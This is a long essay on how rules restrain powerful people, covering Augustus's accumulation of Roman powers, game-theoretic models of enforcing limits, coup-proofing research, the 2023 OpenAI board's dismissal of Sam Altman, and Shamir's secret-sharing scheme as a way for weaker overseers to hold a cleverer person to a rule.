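- By the first century BC, a candidate for consul had to be about 42 and to have held lower offices first.
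- In an emergency, a consul could appoint a dictator, who had no equal colleague but had to leave within six months.

The dictatorship let Rome act as quickly as a monarchy for a short time. Burden-Strevens's *The Republican Dictatorship* notes that tribunes could not veto a dictator and citizens could not appeal against his punishments, though according to one ancient account he could not draw freely on the treasury or ride a horse in the city.

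In law, most of these were blocking safeguards. A consul's authority ended with the year whatever his intentions, and a single tribune's veto stopped a bill. But tribunes had no police, so a veto worked only if everybody else treated it as final. The Republic protected itself from its generals mainly by keeping them away from Rome. A general lost his command when he crossed the city's sacred boundary, so he normally came home as a private citizen.

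### Four men who broke the rules first

By the time Augustus entered politics, four generals had already broken most of these limits:

- **104–100 BC.** Gaius Marius held the consulship five years in a row, at first because voters wanted him to stop an invasion by northern tribes.
- **88–79 BC.** Lucius Cornelius Sulla twice took Rome with an army and became dictator with no six-month limit. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. He then tightened the rules on ages and intervals, crippled the tribunes' veto and retired.
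- **70–52 BC.** Pompey became consul at 35 without having held the lower offices, and helped to restore the tribunes' powers. In 55 BC a new law gave him and his ally Crassus five-year commands with "as many soldiers as they wished", according to Cassius Dio, in his *Roman History*. In 52 BC Pompey became consul without a colleague, a compromise that avoided making him dictator.
- **49–44 BC.** Julius Caesar won a civil war against Pompey. Cassius Dio reports that in 48 BC Caesar received the right to be consul for five years running, a dictatorship of a year, and a tribune's authority practically for life. In early 44 BC he became dictator for life, and on March 15 a group of senators stabbed him to death.

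The senate or the people voted to authorize many of these breaches, usually during an emergency. Cassius Dio remarks that the grants made to Caesar gave "some show of legal authority" to things his army already let him do. After Caesar's murder, the consul Mark Antony had the dictatorship abolished, although the danger had not come from the title.

### From a private army to sole survivor

Caesar's will named his 18-year-old great-nephew Gaius Octavius as his heir and adopted son. Historians call him Octavian for the years before 27 BC, but he called himself Caesar, and the name brought him soldiers.

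Only someone with a command from the senate or people could lawfully lead troops. Octavian had none in the autumn of 44 BC, when he toured the towns where Caesar had settled his veterans and raised perhaps 10,000 men. Two of Antony's legions, units of about 5,000 infantry, then deserted to Octavian. The senate could have declared him a public enemy. But the orator Cicero thought Antony more dangerous and wanted to use Octavian against him. Because the senators needed Octavian, they excused his breach of the law and gave him a legal command on January 1, 43 BC.

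Octavian next became consul without meeting the minimum age or winning a free election. Both consuls died that April in fighting against Antony, and the senate gave the overall command to someone other than Octavian. He marched on Rome with eight legions, and three legions brought in to oppose him changed sides. According to Suetonius's *The Life of Augustus*, when senators hesitated to make Octavian consul, a centurion showed them the hilt of his sword and said, "This will make him consul, if you do not." Octavian was 19, more than 20 years too young. Cassius Dio writes that he thanked the senators as if they had done him a favor.

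In November 43 BC Octavian, the future Augustus, made peace with Antony and with Marcus Lepidus, another of Caesar's generals. A law appointed the three of them triumvirs, a board to organize the state, for five years. They governed without consulting the senate, suspending the Republic's system of annual officials who could block one another. They also revived Sulla's practice of issuing death lists. Thousands died, and Cicero was among the first. The triumvirs' term ran out at the end of 38 BC, but they kept using their powers until they obtained another five-year term in 37.

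During the triumvirate, the other two members restrained Octavian more than any law did, because each had an army. In 36 BC, Lepidus's soldiers deserted him and Octavian removed him from the triumvirate. That left only Antony, who controlled the eastern half of the empire.

The triumvirate's second term expired at the end of 33 BC, leaving Octavian without a clear legal position. On January 1, one of the new consuls denounced him in the senate and made a proposal that a tribune vetoed. Octavian soon appeared in the senate with an armed escort, and both consuls fled to Antony. Italy and then the western provinces swore a personal oath of allegiance to Octavian, which gave him a claim to lead that did not depend on holding office and had no end date. In the *Res Gestae*, his account of his own career, he calls the oath voluntary. Fagan allows that it may have been carefully staged.

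Octavian became consul again in 31 BC and defeated Antony at the sea battle of Actium that September. Antony killed himself the following year as Octavian took Egypt. Octavian remained consul until 23 BC, for nine consecutive years. A Roman who observed the ten-year interval between consulships would have needed 80 years to get from his first to his ninth.

### The settlements of 27 and 23 BC

Octavian was openly breaking custom by holding the consulship every year, and Caesar's murder had shown how dangerous it was to look like a king. On January 13, 27 BC, he told the senate that he was giving up his powers. He had primed his friends, according to Cassius Dio, excerpted in Győri's *Settlement of 28-27 BC*. The senators begged him to stay. He agreed to govern most of Spain, Gaul, Syria, Cyprus and Egypt for ten years, and left the more peaceful provinces to the senate. Three days later the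 senate named him Augustus, a word with religious overtones. Cassius Dio writes that he had wanted to be called Romulus, after Rome's first king, but gave up the idea when he saw that people suspected him of wanting to be king.

This settlement put Augustus in command of most of the legions, which the Republic had divided among competing governors. Cassius Dio reports that the senate's governors served for a year, drew lots for their posts and wore no sword, while Augustus chose his own governors and kept them as long as he liked. A few of the senate's governors still had legions at first, so Dio overstates a little when he says the real purpose was to leave the senators "unarmed and unprepared for battle".

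Augustus could also stop a rival without using a formal power. Marcus Crassus, the governor of Macedonia, had personally killed an enemy leader and claimed a rare honor for it. Augustus had the claim rejected on a technicality. Crassus disappears from the surviving records after celebrating his victory.

In 23 BC Augustus resigned the consulship. He had taken nine of the 18 regular consulships over nine years, which left ambitious nobles with half as many chances at the highest office. He picked Lucius Sestius to replace him, a man who had fought for Brutus, one of Caesar's assassins, and still kept pictures of Brutus. Cassius Dio reports that in return the senate gave Augustus the power of a tribune, though he never became one, and the power of a proconsul, or provincial governor, with authority above every other governor. His power as proconsul did not lapse when he crossed the city's sacred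 boundary into Rome.

Scholars dispute whether Augustus's authority formally outranked that of other governors or equaled it. Either way, decrees found in Cyrenaica, a North African province under the senate, show that he intervened in the province's internal affairs.

Augustus collected further powers and honors over the next two decades. In 22 BC he took charge of Rome's grain supply. Cassius Dio says that in 19 BC he accepted a consul's authority for life and, for five years, the powers of a censor, the official who revised the list of senators and counted the citizens. The lifelong consular authority is doubtful because Suetonius reviews his offices at length without mentioning it. The sources also disagree about whether he became supervisor of morals. Dio says he accepted the post for five years and Suetonius says he held it for life, but Augustus says he refused it three times and did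 the work with his tribune's power.

Lepidus had kept the post of chief priest after his fall from power. Augustus waited for him to die before taking it in 12 BC, because custom let a chief priest serve for life. In 2 BC the senate and people named Augustus Father of his Country. The title encouraged Romans to think of him as the head of their household, though it gave him no new legal power.

### Taking the powers and leaving the offices

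The Republic had attached its limits to offices, so a person who held the powers without the offices could escape the limits. Augustus did this again and again:

| Power he held | Office it came from | Limits he escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Vetoing acts, proposing laws and summoning the people | Tribune | One-year term; open only to plebeians |
| Commanding legions and provinces | Proconsul | Usually one province and a short term; command lost on entering Rome |
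| A consul's authority (disputed) | Consul | One-year term; an equal colleague; ten-year interval |
| Revising the senate and counting the citizens | Censor | Term of about 18 months; an elected colleague |

An ordinary tribune held power for only a year, and any of his nine colleagues could veto him. Augustus was not eligible to be a tribune because he was a patrician, a member of Rome's old hereditary nobility. The ten elected tribunes could still legally have vetoed his proposals, but Cassius Dio writes that after 12 BC hardly anyone wanted the office "because its power had been abolished", and Augustus had to make other officials nominate candidates.

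Tacitus explains in *The Annals* that Augustus devised the title of tribunician power because he wanted supremacy without being called king or dictator. Cassius Dio thinks emperors kept the Republican names to suggest that they had only the powers others had granted them.

The Republic had begun to separate powers from offices before Augustus. From 326 BC it sometimes let a consul keep his command after his year ended, acting "in place of a consul", so that he could continue a war. This established that a man could have a consul's military power without being consul. Caesar later did something similar with a tribune's authority. Augustus could therefore point to a precedent for most of his powers, though nobody before him had combined so many.

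In the *Res Gestae*, Augustus claims that after 27 BC he had no more power "than those who were my colleagues in any magistracy". This is defensible if each office is considered separately. Augustus and his general Marcus Agrippa were both consuls in 27 BC, and each had a consul's full authority, but Agrippa did not also have Augustus's provinces and legions. Augustus shared the tribune's power only with colleagues he had asked for.

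To close this gap, a rule would have to limit the power itself, whatever its holder's title. Otherwise someone who must leave one office may exercise the same power from another, as some modern presidents have done by becoming prime minister.

### Renewals, and a dispute over five years

Augustus took his provinces in 27 BC for ten years and promised to return them sooner if he pacified them sooner. He gave back Cyprus and southern Gaul but took Dalmatia, on the Adriatic coast. Cassius Dio lists further grants of five, five, ten, ten and ten years, and says Augustus accepted the last one "with seeming reluctance". Together with the first, these grants covered 50 years, and Augustus died in the forty-first.

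In theory, the senate had five chances to refuse to renew Augustus's command of the legions. Fagan calls this an "illusion of choice" and thinks the illusion was what mattered. A single vote to give one man that command for 50 years would have looked like making him king. Each renewal added only a few years, and a senator who objected would have had to oppose the army's paymaster, probably alone. Removing Augustus might also have restarted the civil wars.

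The old rule requiring ten years between consulships had forced a consul out even when everyone wanted him to stay. A fixed term without a ban on renewal only determines when the next vote takes place. *The Death of the Roman Republic?* (Lane, 2026) draws on the historian John Rich's description of the process as "making the emergency permanent". Augustus justified his command by the dangers facing his provinces, and a large empire always had a dangerous frontier.

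Fagan also says that Augustus received the tribune's power for five years at a time, but Augustus writes that a law gave it to him for life, and Suetonius and Cassius Dio agree. The five-year terms probably belonged to the colleagues who shared the power with him. Suetonius mentions colleagues who held it for five years, and Cassius Dio says that Agrippa received it for that long in 18 BC. Augustus numbered the years he held the tribune's power, but he may have done so only to date his rule.

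Cassius Dio is less consistent about the proconsul's power. He says Augustus received it "once and for all and for life" in 23 BC, but also lists the later renewals. Both could be true if Augustus held the general authority for life and his particular provinces for fixed terms. In that case, most of the appearance of choice came from the votes on the provinces.

### Three accounts of the same career

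In the *Res Gestae*, Augustus presents himself as a servant of the senate. Damtoft Poulsen (2023), in *Conflicting Reports?*, counts 26 references to the senate in it, and in 22 of them the senate authorizes or rewards him. Augustus writes that he raised his first army to free the state from a faction, and that the senate then gave him a command. But he writes that "the people" chose him as consul and triumvir. Damtoft Poulsen points out that this change hides how he had forced both appointments on the senate.

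Augustus also boasts that more than 700 senators served under him in the war against Antony, including 83 who were or later became consuls. Counting the later ones overstates his support at the time, since he could help his followers become consuls after he won. Yet he openly says in the *Res Gestae* that he had "absolute control of affairs" before he handed the state back.

Tacitus, writing about a century after Augustus died, says that Augustus took power "by degrees". He won over the soldiers with gifts, the people with cheap grain and everyone with peace, while he absorbed the functions of the senate, the officials and the laws. Nobody opposed him, because war and the death lists had killed the boldest men. The surviving nobles found that obedience brought them money and promotion.

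Many readers think Tacitus is exposing a gap between the appearance and the reality of power, though *The Return of the King?* (Malloch, 2022) disputes this. But the passage does not require Augustus to have fooled anybody, because nobles who were doing well under him had a reason to keep quiet even if they understood what he was doing.

Cassius Dio, a senator of the early third century, says bluntly that Rome had become a monarchy, and he approved. He gives the fullest account of the legal steps, but he wrote more than 200 years later, under emperors whose powers nobody had to renew. He also states Augustus's private motives more confidently than he could have known them. He says that in 24 BC the senate freed Augustus "from all compulsion of the laws", and connects this with a planned gift of money to the public. The exemption was probably much narrower, since Augustus went on collecting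 separate legal powers for years afterwards.

In all three accounts, Augustus gained control through civil war and only later gave it a legal form. The accounts differ on whether the handover of 27 BC was real.

### Did Augustus out-plan the Republic?

There is good evidence that Augustus planned carefully. After returning to Rome in 29 BC, he waited about 18 months before staging the handover. He avoided the titles that had helped get Caesar killed, and gave up the consulship when it was causing resentment. Caesar, like Augustus, had loyal legions and no rival army left to fight, but he lived only a year after his last victory, while Augustus lived 44 years after Actium.

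The comparison with Caesar suggests that tact mattered, but many of the nobles who might have killed Augustus were already dead, and he was better protected than Caesar had been. Suetonius reports that while Augustus was revising the senate's membership, he was thought to wear armor under his tunic and keep ten strong friends beside his chair. One historian said that senators could approach him only one at a time, after being searched.

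Fagan doubts that Augustus had a single plan and thinks the arrangement grew piecemeal, sometimes with foresight and sometimes in reaction to events. The settlement of 23 BC, for instance, was too subtle for much of its audience. According to *Summi fastigii vocabulum*, the common people disliked it so much that they spent five years trying to make Augustus consul again. This is evidence against a master plan but not against political skill, since good planners adjust to unexpected trouble.

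Augustus was also very lucky. The two consuls who outranked him in 43 BC died within days of each other, and Agrippa won the decisive sea battles for him. Suetonius describes how he lost his camp in the first battle at Philippi, where he and Antony fought Caesar's assassins, and how gladiators nearly cut him off during a siege. In the war for Sicily he escaped one attack with barely a ship, narrowly avoided capture on a beach, and survived an attempt on his life. If he had a four in five chance of surviving each of these five dangers, his chance of surviving them all was about one in three. Several ambitious men were fighting for control of Rome, and whichever one survived would probably have looked like a master strategist afterwards.

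Money and soldiers explain much of Augustus's control. In 41 BC, as Octavian, he evicted Italian farmers to give their land to his veterans, which nearly ruined him. After he took Egypt, he could afford to buy land. The *Res Gestae* lists 860 million sesterces for soldiers' land, 400 million for discharge payments and 170 million for a military treasury. A legionary earned about 900 sesterces a year, so the total of 1,430 million would have covered more than 11 years' basic pay for 28 legions of 5,000 men. The troops swore loyalty to Augustus and depended on him for their wages and pensions.

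Exhaustion also helped Augustus. By 30 BC Romans had been through almost 20 years of civil war, and he was offering peace. They would presumably have welcomed peace from Antony too, so exhaustion better explains why they accepted a single ruler than why that ruler was Augustus.

Augustus seems to have gained sole power mostly through force, money and the deaths of his opponents, and Antony might well have ruled alone if he had won at Actium. Augustus's skill probably mattered more afterwards, when he had to make his rule acceptable and stay alive.

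Augustus is weak evidence that a cleverer person can defeat sound institutions by intelligence alone, because four generals had already broken the Republic's checks and he had an army at nearly every step. Nobody can measure how far his judgment exceeded that of his opponents. Cicero was among the most brilliant men in Rome, yet his plan to use Octavian against Antony ended in his murder.

The case is stronger evidence that a person can satisfy many rules one at a time while defeating their common purpose, if the people who apply them consider each request separately. Finding such a route takes foresight, but using it afterwards may not. In AD 37 the senate gave Caligula, who was 24 and had almost no experience of government, nearly all the powers that Augustus had spent decades collecting. About 30 years later, a law that Győri quotes let the emperor Vespasian do whatever he judged to be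 in the state's interest, and cited Augustus as a precedent.

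## Who makes a powerful officeholder obey the rules?

The Roman senate could legally have refused to renew Augustus's command, but nobody could have enforced a refusal against his legions. Other safeguards also need someone to enforce them. A supervisor has to punish missile crews who break the two-person rule, an inspector has to check the supervisor, and somebody has to watch the inspector. This chain either goes on forever or ends with someone nobody oversees.

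### Guards who watch each other

The best-known form of the problem is the Roman poet Juvenal's question, "Who will guard the guards themselves?" He was writing about husbands who put their wives under guard, and he meant that nobody could trust the guards either. The economist Leonid Hurwicz, who shared a Nobel prize in 2007 for his work on designing institutions, took up the question in his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007).

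Hurwicz first disputed the claim, made by some economists, that a Nash equilibrium is self-enforcing. Economists often analyze a set of rules as a game and look for such an equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Hurwicz objected that this calculation covers only legal moves. A chess player with no better legal move might still gain by shifting a piece while the opponent looks away. Once a model includes illegal moves, somebody has to make them unattractive, so guards are still needed. He added that a normally law-abiding player may see no advantage in obeying the rules when everyone else is breaking them.

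He then described several ways to stop the regress. Some rules can be enforced without a human guard, for example by devices in parking lots that slash the tires of drivers who leave by the wrong exit. Guards can also form a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. In a democracy, voters can complete the circle, because the police guard the voters and the voters can vote out the officials who supervise the police.

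Sometimes ambition is enough to make officials enforce the rules. In one of Hurwicz's examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Senior judicial officials broke up the arrangement with a sting operation, which protected them from blame and helped their careers. Hurwicz also believed in "intervenors", people who have the power to stop corruption and whose ethics rule out joining it. He thought they might be rare, and an institution that depends on them still has to choose trustworthy people.

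Hurwicz says the circle of guards works if watching makes people honest, but that assumes away much of the problem. Three guards who trust each other could steal the treasure and split it. Unequal strength is just as dangerous. If guard 1 has the only weapon, guard 2 may see the theft but be unable to stop it alone. Guard 2 then needs guard 3's help, and each will want to know that the other is coming before confronting an armed thief.

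### Why both groups have to resist

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast treats policing a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens. They can stop abuses if they act together, but they may not manage to.

Suppose a country has two groups, farmers and merchants, and the ruler can take 3 from one of them. Resisting costs each group 1, and resistance works only if both resist. If the ruler goes after the farmers, the results are:

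| | Merchants resist | Merchants stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers resist | Farmers −1, merchants −1 | Farmers −4, merchants 0 |
| Farmers submit | Farmers −3, merchants −1 | Farmers −3, merchants 0 |

The merchants lose 1 by resisting and nothing by staying out, whatever the farmers do. The farmers can see this, so they submit. The ruler takes 3, although the two groups could have prevented it for a total loss of 2.

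The merchants have a reason to help only if they expect to be next. Let *q* be the chance that the ruler will later take 3 from the merchants unless the two groups stop him now, and let *r* be the chance that the farmers will resist. The merchants should join in when

*r* × *q* × 3 > 1.

If *q* is 0.6 and the merchants think the farmers are equally likely to submit or fight, the left side is 0.9 and the merchants stay at home. If they are 90 percent sure that the farmers will fight, the left side rises to 1.62 and they join. The farmers make a similar calculation, and should resist if they see more than a one-in-three chance of getting help. Each group's willingness to act therefore depends on what it expects the other to do.

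Madison was right that a parchment barrier stops nobody by itself, but a clear written limit, such as a two-term rule, can help people know when to act together. Everyone who sees a breach knows that the others can see it too. That may be part of the reason crowds have sometimes gathered so quickly against presidents who tried to stay past their limit.

The ruler also makes a calculation. Suppose that staying in office is worth 12 to the ruler, that a successful breach adds 3, and that joint resistance would end the ruler's career. If the chance of joint resistance is *R*, the breach pays only when

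3 × (1 − *R*) > 12 × *R*,

which means when *R* is below 20 percent. Citizens do not have to be certain to rise up, so long as the ruler has enough to lose. Weingast calls a democracy stable when officials find it in their own interest to respect its limits, and a constitution that achieves this is self-enforcing. No outside guard has to stand over it. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, treat legal order more generally as a matter of coordination.

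A ruler can weaken this protection by lawfully changing the limits on their power, because citizens then have no breach to point to. PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?* summarizes an article on seventeenth-century England in which Weingast and the economic historian Douglass North argued that the same rules have very different effects depending on whether a ruler can easily revise them.

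### How a ruler can keep people from acting together

A ruler can divide the groups by giving away a small part of what he takes. Suppose he takes 3 from the farmers, gives 1 of it to the merchants and keeps 2. If the merchants helped the farmers, they would now lose that gift on top of what they lose by resisting. Even if they were certain that the farmers would fight, they would join only if *q* were above two in three, whereas one in three was enough before. Convincing the merchants that only farmers will ever be targets works the same way and may require no payment, which is one reason for a ruler to start with a group that everybody else dislikes.

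A ruler can also take the 3 in six steps of 0.5. The farmers lose 1 by resisting any one step and save only 0.5, so resisting makes sense only if they recognize the step as one of a series. The problem gets worse if each step has an innocent explanation, because even farmers who are sure that the ruler has broken the rules have to guess whether the merchants agree, and the merchants have to guess what the farmers think. People can disagree in good faith about whether delaying an election by a month because of a flood is sensible or an abuse. By the time they agree, the ruler may have arrested the people who would have organized the protests.

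The model leaves out some obstacles to resisting the ruler. It treats each group as a single person, but every merchant would prefer that other merchants take the risk. It also assumes that resistance works whenever both groups join in. A ruler with a loyal army can sometimes defeat them both, so the outcome depends heavily on whom the soldiers obey.

### Can rival armies guard each other?

Many governments guard against military coups by counterbalancing, which means keeping rival armed forces so that none can seize power alone. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had a Republican Guard, a Special Republican Guard and a militia alongside the regular army. Elected governments do this too. According to Good Authority, India's early leaders invested in internal security forces to protect the government.

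The political scientist Erica De Bruin has made the most detailed study of whether counterbalancing the army with rival security forces works. She used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to trace the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years (De Bruin, *6+1 Questions*, 2021). She recorded who supervised each force, how it was staffed and equipped, and where it was deployed, which let her identify the forces that could plausibly fight the army. She also included rulers who fell, whereas earlier studies had often looked only at rulers who counterbalanced and survived, which makes it hard to tell whether the rival forces had saved them.

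In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced the military with rival armed forces. To learn why, she examined sixteen attempts in detail, of which twelve failed and four succeeded. Rival forces might obstruct a coup because officers in separate organizations seldom meet and cannot easily plot together. They might also resist because a new regime would probably demote or disband them. De Bruin found that the second explanation mattered more. Presidential guards and militarized police resist largely to protect their own position, as Madison hoped senators would.

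But counterbalancing does not seem to discourage coup attempts. De Bruin found that rulers who did it faced no fewer attempts, and that setting up a new force raised the risk of one in the following year. Officers resent a new rival for money and recruits, and they have a reason to act before it is ready. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of her book, reports that the extra risk came with new popular militias and intelligence services. She found no clear effect for presidential guards or militarized police.

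An invented example shows how much a rival force's first year can matter. Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed. Suppose a country has a 4 percent chance of an attempt each year and half of them succeed, so the ruler's yearly risk of being overthrown is 2 percent. An established rival force cuts the success rate to 35 percent, which lowers the risk to 1.4 percent. But in the year the ruler creates the force, the chance of an attempt doubles to 8 percent and the recruits cannot yet stop one, so the risk is 4 percent. The ruler then needs more than three years at the lower risk to make up for the added risk.

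In Ghana, Kwame Nkrumah built up a presidential guard, and the army overthrew him in 1966. In Mali, Modibo Keïta developed a popular militia and fell to a coup in 1968. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba relied on paramilitary police and survived. De Bruin takes these four cases to suggest that the type of force a leader builds up affects how much the army resents it. But Ghana doesn't fit her wider data well, because presidential guards did not noticeably raise the risk of a coup elsewhere, and four cases are too few to settle the question.

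Another possible explanation for the timing is that the danger came first, and the ruler created the new force because of rumors of a plot. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin acknowledges that she cannot rule this out. A reviewer at PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, wanted to see how far her results on coup success depend on how she measured counterbalancing. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines timing as part of the explanation for how rulers manage to counterbalance when the army might retaliate.

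Rival forces can also make a failed coup bloodier. Coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but De Bruin found that they are more likely to when an armed counterweight exists. She contrasts a bloodless coup in the Dominican Republic in 1963 with one in 1965 that grew into a civil war. The guards may also attempt a coup themselves. In September 2015, Burkina Faso's presidential guard arrested the interim president. The regular army checked the guard by marching on the capital and forcing it to release him.

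De Bruin's evidence is about soldiers who try to remove a ruler, and she notes that her book does not cover rulers who seize extra power. Counterbalancing may even make such a power grab easier. If the army and the police both answer to the president and distrust each other, they cannot easily refuse an illegal order together. A country that wanted rival forces to restrain its president would have to put some of them under someone else, such as state governors, and accept a higher risk that the forces would fight each other.

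### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive. The directors had clear legal authority to remove him, but they couldn't keep him out of the job, even though he had no soldiers to defend him.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019, to pay for computing, it set up a business that offered investors a capped return, but the nonprofit's board kept control and was supposed to put the mission ahead of profit. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article about the journalist Karen Hao's book on the company, describes this as a system OpenAI designed from the start to restrain its leaders. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later testified that the founders did not think any one person should control an AI more capable than people, "no matter how good their intents are" (Ortutay and O'Brien,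 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

By late 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, held two of the seats. The other four members, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and outside directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, could outvote them. The staff had no vote, and neither did Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars and supplied most of the computing power.

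On Friday, November 17, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board had fired him. The board announced that he "was not consistently candid" with it, and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Murati soon began trying to bring Altman back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft offered Altman a job and said it would hire colleagues who followed him.

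More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to do so, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Murati signed first. Sutskever, who was still on the board, also signed and threatened to quit unless the board resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). Altman was back in his job within five days. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board.

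### What each side said

Much of the detail comes from a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and now owns a competitor. Toner testified that the directors fired Altman over a pattern of behavior, involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, rather than for any single reason. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

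Murati, whose complaints had supplied much of the memo's evidence, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). She also said he had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

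Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the board (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors had offered little to justify it, according to Quartz (2026). The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm concluded in 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

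Murati and Sutskever both said they had feared for the company, but neither said they had changed their mind about Altman's conduct. Sutskever testified that he signed the letter to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, and Murati said in June 2026 that it would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned. Employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was now in doubt. All these witnesses were recalling events more than two years old, and Murati and Sutskever now run their own AI companies.

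### Why the vote was not enough

Weingast's model explains much of what happened, with the board's supporters in the position of the farmers. An employee who sided with the directors needed to believe that others would too. The directors had accused Altman of a lack of candor but gave no example that staff could check, so employees had to decide whether to trust a vague charge or a boss they knew. Missing money would have been a breach that everyone could see.

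Altman's side found it much easier to coordinate. Its demand was simple, and employees could see from the growing list of signatures how many others had joined. Leaving alone would have meant giving up a salary and valuable shares, but Microsoft's offer made it far less risky to leave together. Once most of the staff had signed, anyone who stayed loyal to the board could expect to work at an almost empty company.

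Murati's choice probably mattered more than most, because the board had put her in charge. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which side would win and did not realize that she was the one deciding it. Had Murati publicly defended the dismissal on the first day, some of her colleagues might have waited to hear the board's reasons. But nobody can say whether enough of them would have, and Microsoft would still have had its own interests to protect.

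The letter had no legal force. The directors could have rejected it and kept control of a company with perhaps 70 employees. They had voted to give several hundred people a new leader, and those people refused to accept the change. A dismissal takes effect only when engineers, suppliers and banks act on it, so the power to dismiss depends on their cooperation. A court can sometimes order people to comply, but it cannot order engineers to keep working for a board they distrust.

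Whether this was a failure depends on who was right about Altman. If the directors were right, a safeguard meant to put the mission before profit failed the first time anyone used it. If they were wrong, the employees corrected the board's mistake, much as voters do at the top of Hurwicz's system. Many employees stood to lose a lot of money, so they were not neutral, but they were not simply Altman's followers either. Three years later, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) described how staff had prevailed over one of the company's leaders.

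Sutskever said under oath that he did not show Altman the memo because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He also said that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, and that inexperienced directors rushed the process. With more preparation, the directors could have written down specific incidents, checked them with the people involved, and made sure that the interim chief executive and Microsoft would support the decision. But each extra person they told could have warned Altman, who was better than they were at winning people over. Keeping the plans secret let the board surprise him, and it also meant that almost nobody was ready to support the directors.

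## When can a weaker overseer hold a much cleverer person to a rule?

Sutskever hid his memo from Altman because he expected Altman to outmaneuver the board. Secrecy is a common but fragile defense against a cleverer person. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved that cleverness gives no advantage in a few tasks. Each proof rests on assumptions that the overseer has to make true in practice.

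### Splitting a secret into shares

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, the cabinet needs a separate lock for every group of five, which those five can't open but each of the other six can. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

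Shamir used arithmetic instead of locks. In the simplest version, two people must work together to recover a secret number from 0 to 10. The arithmetic is modulo 11, meaning only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts.

1. The secret is 5. A dealer picks a multiplier at random from 0 to 10, and it happens to be 3.
2. The dealer writes down *f*(*x*) = 5 + 3*x*.
3. The first person receives *f*(1) = 8. The second receives *f*(2) = 11, which is 0 modulo 11.
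4. To recover the secret, the two people subtract the first share from the second. They get −8, which is 3 modulo 11, so the multiplier was 3 and the secret is 8 − 3 = 5.

The first person alone knows only that the secret and the multiplier add up to 8, counting only the remainder after dividing by 11. If the secret were 0, the multiplier would be 8. If the secret were 10, the multiplier would be 9, because 19 leaves a remainder of 8. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one multiplier, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any multiplier. The share therefore leaves every secret as likely as it was before, and nobody, however clever, can recover the secret from it. A compartment gives weaker protection, since a good physicist may work out the rest of a bomb from one part of it.

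To require three people, the dealer adds an *x*² term with a second random number as its coefficient, and so on for larger groups. If any three of five shares are enough, the owner can lose two and still recover the secret, while a thief who steals two learns nothing about it.

The proof assumes that the dealer chose at random and that too few holders conspire to recover the secret. If the dealer only ever picks 1 or 3, the first person can narrow the secret to 7 or 5. The scheme also doesn't prevent guessing, and one guess in 11 would succeed here, so real systems use much larger numbers.

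The secret is also exposed whenever people put it back together. Shamir imagines a company whose check-signing machine reads the cards of any three executives, rebuilds the signature key, signs the check and destroys the key. Anyone who secretly altered the machine to keep a copy of the key could then sign checks alone.

A dishonest partner can also cheat when the two combine their shares. Suppose the second person holds 0 but claims to hold 1. The pair then calculate the secret as 4. The liar knows how far off the claimed share was and can privately correct the answer to 5, while the honest partner leaves with the wrong number. Cryptographers have since developed ways to check shares for this kind of lie.

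Shamir did deal with a thief who might steal one share this year and another next year. The dealer can keep the same secret but redraw the random numbers. If the multiplier changes from 3 to 7, the shares become 1 and 8. A thief who combines the first person's old share, 8, with the second person's new share, also 8, gets a multiplier of 0 and the wrong secret, 8.

### Codes that are only hard to break

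Most encryption gives weaker protection than secret sharing. Someone who intercepts an encrypted file usually has enough information to recover the message and lacks only a fast enough method. Institutions often use secret sharing to guard the key to such a file, so a brilliant insider with one share could ignore the key and attack the encryption. Splitting the document itself into shares would avoid this, but each share would be as long as the original.

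Nobody has proved that the codes in everyday use are hard to break. Cryptographers rely on hardness assumptions, which are unproven claims that no fast method exists for solving certain problems. One well-known hardness assumption failed in October 2026, though everyday codes did not directly rely on it.

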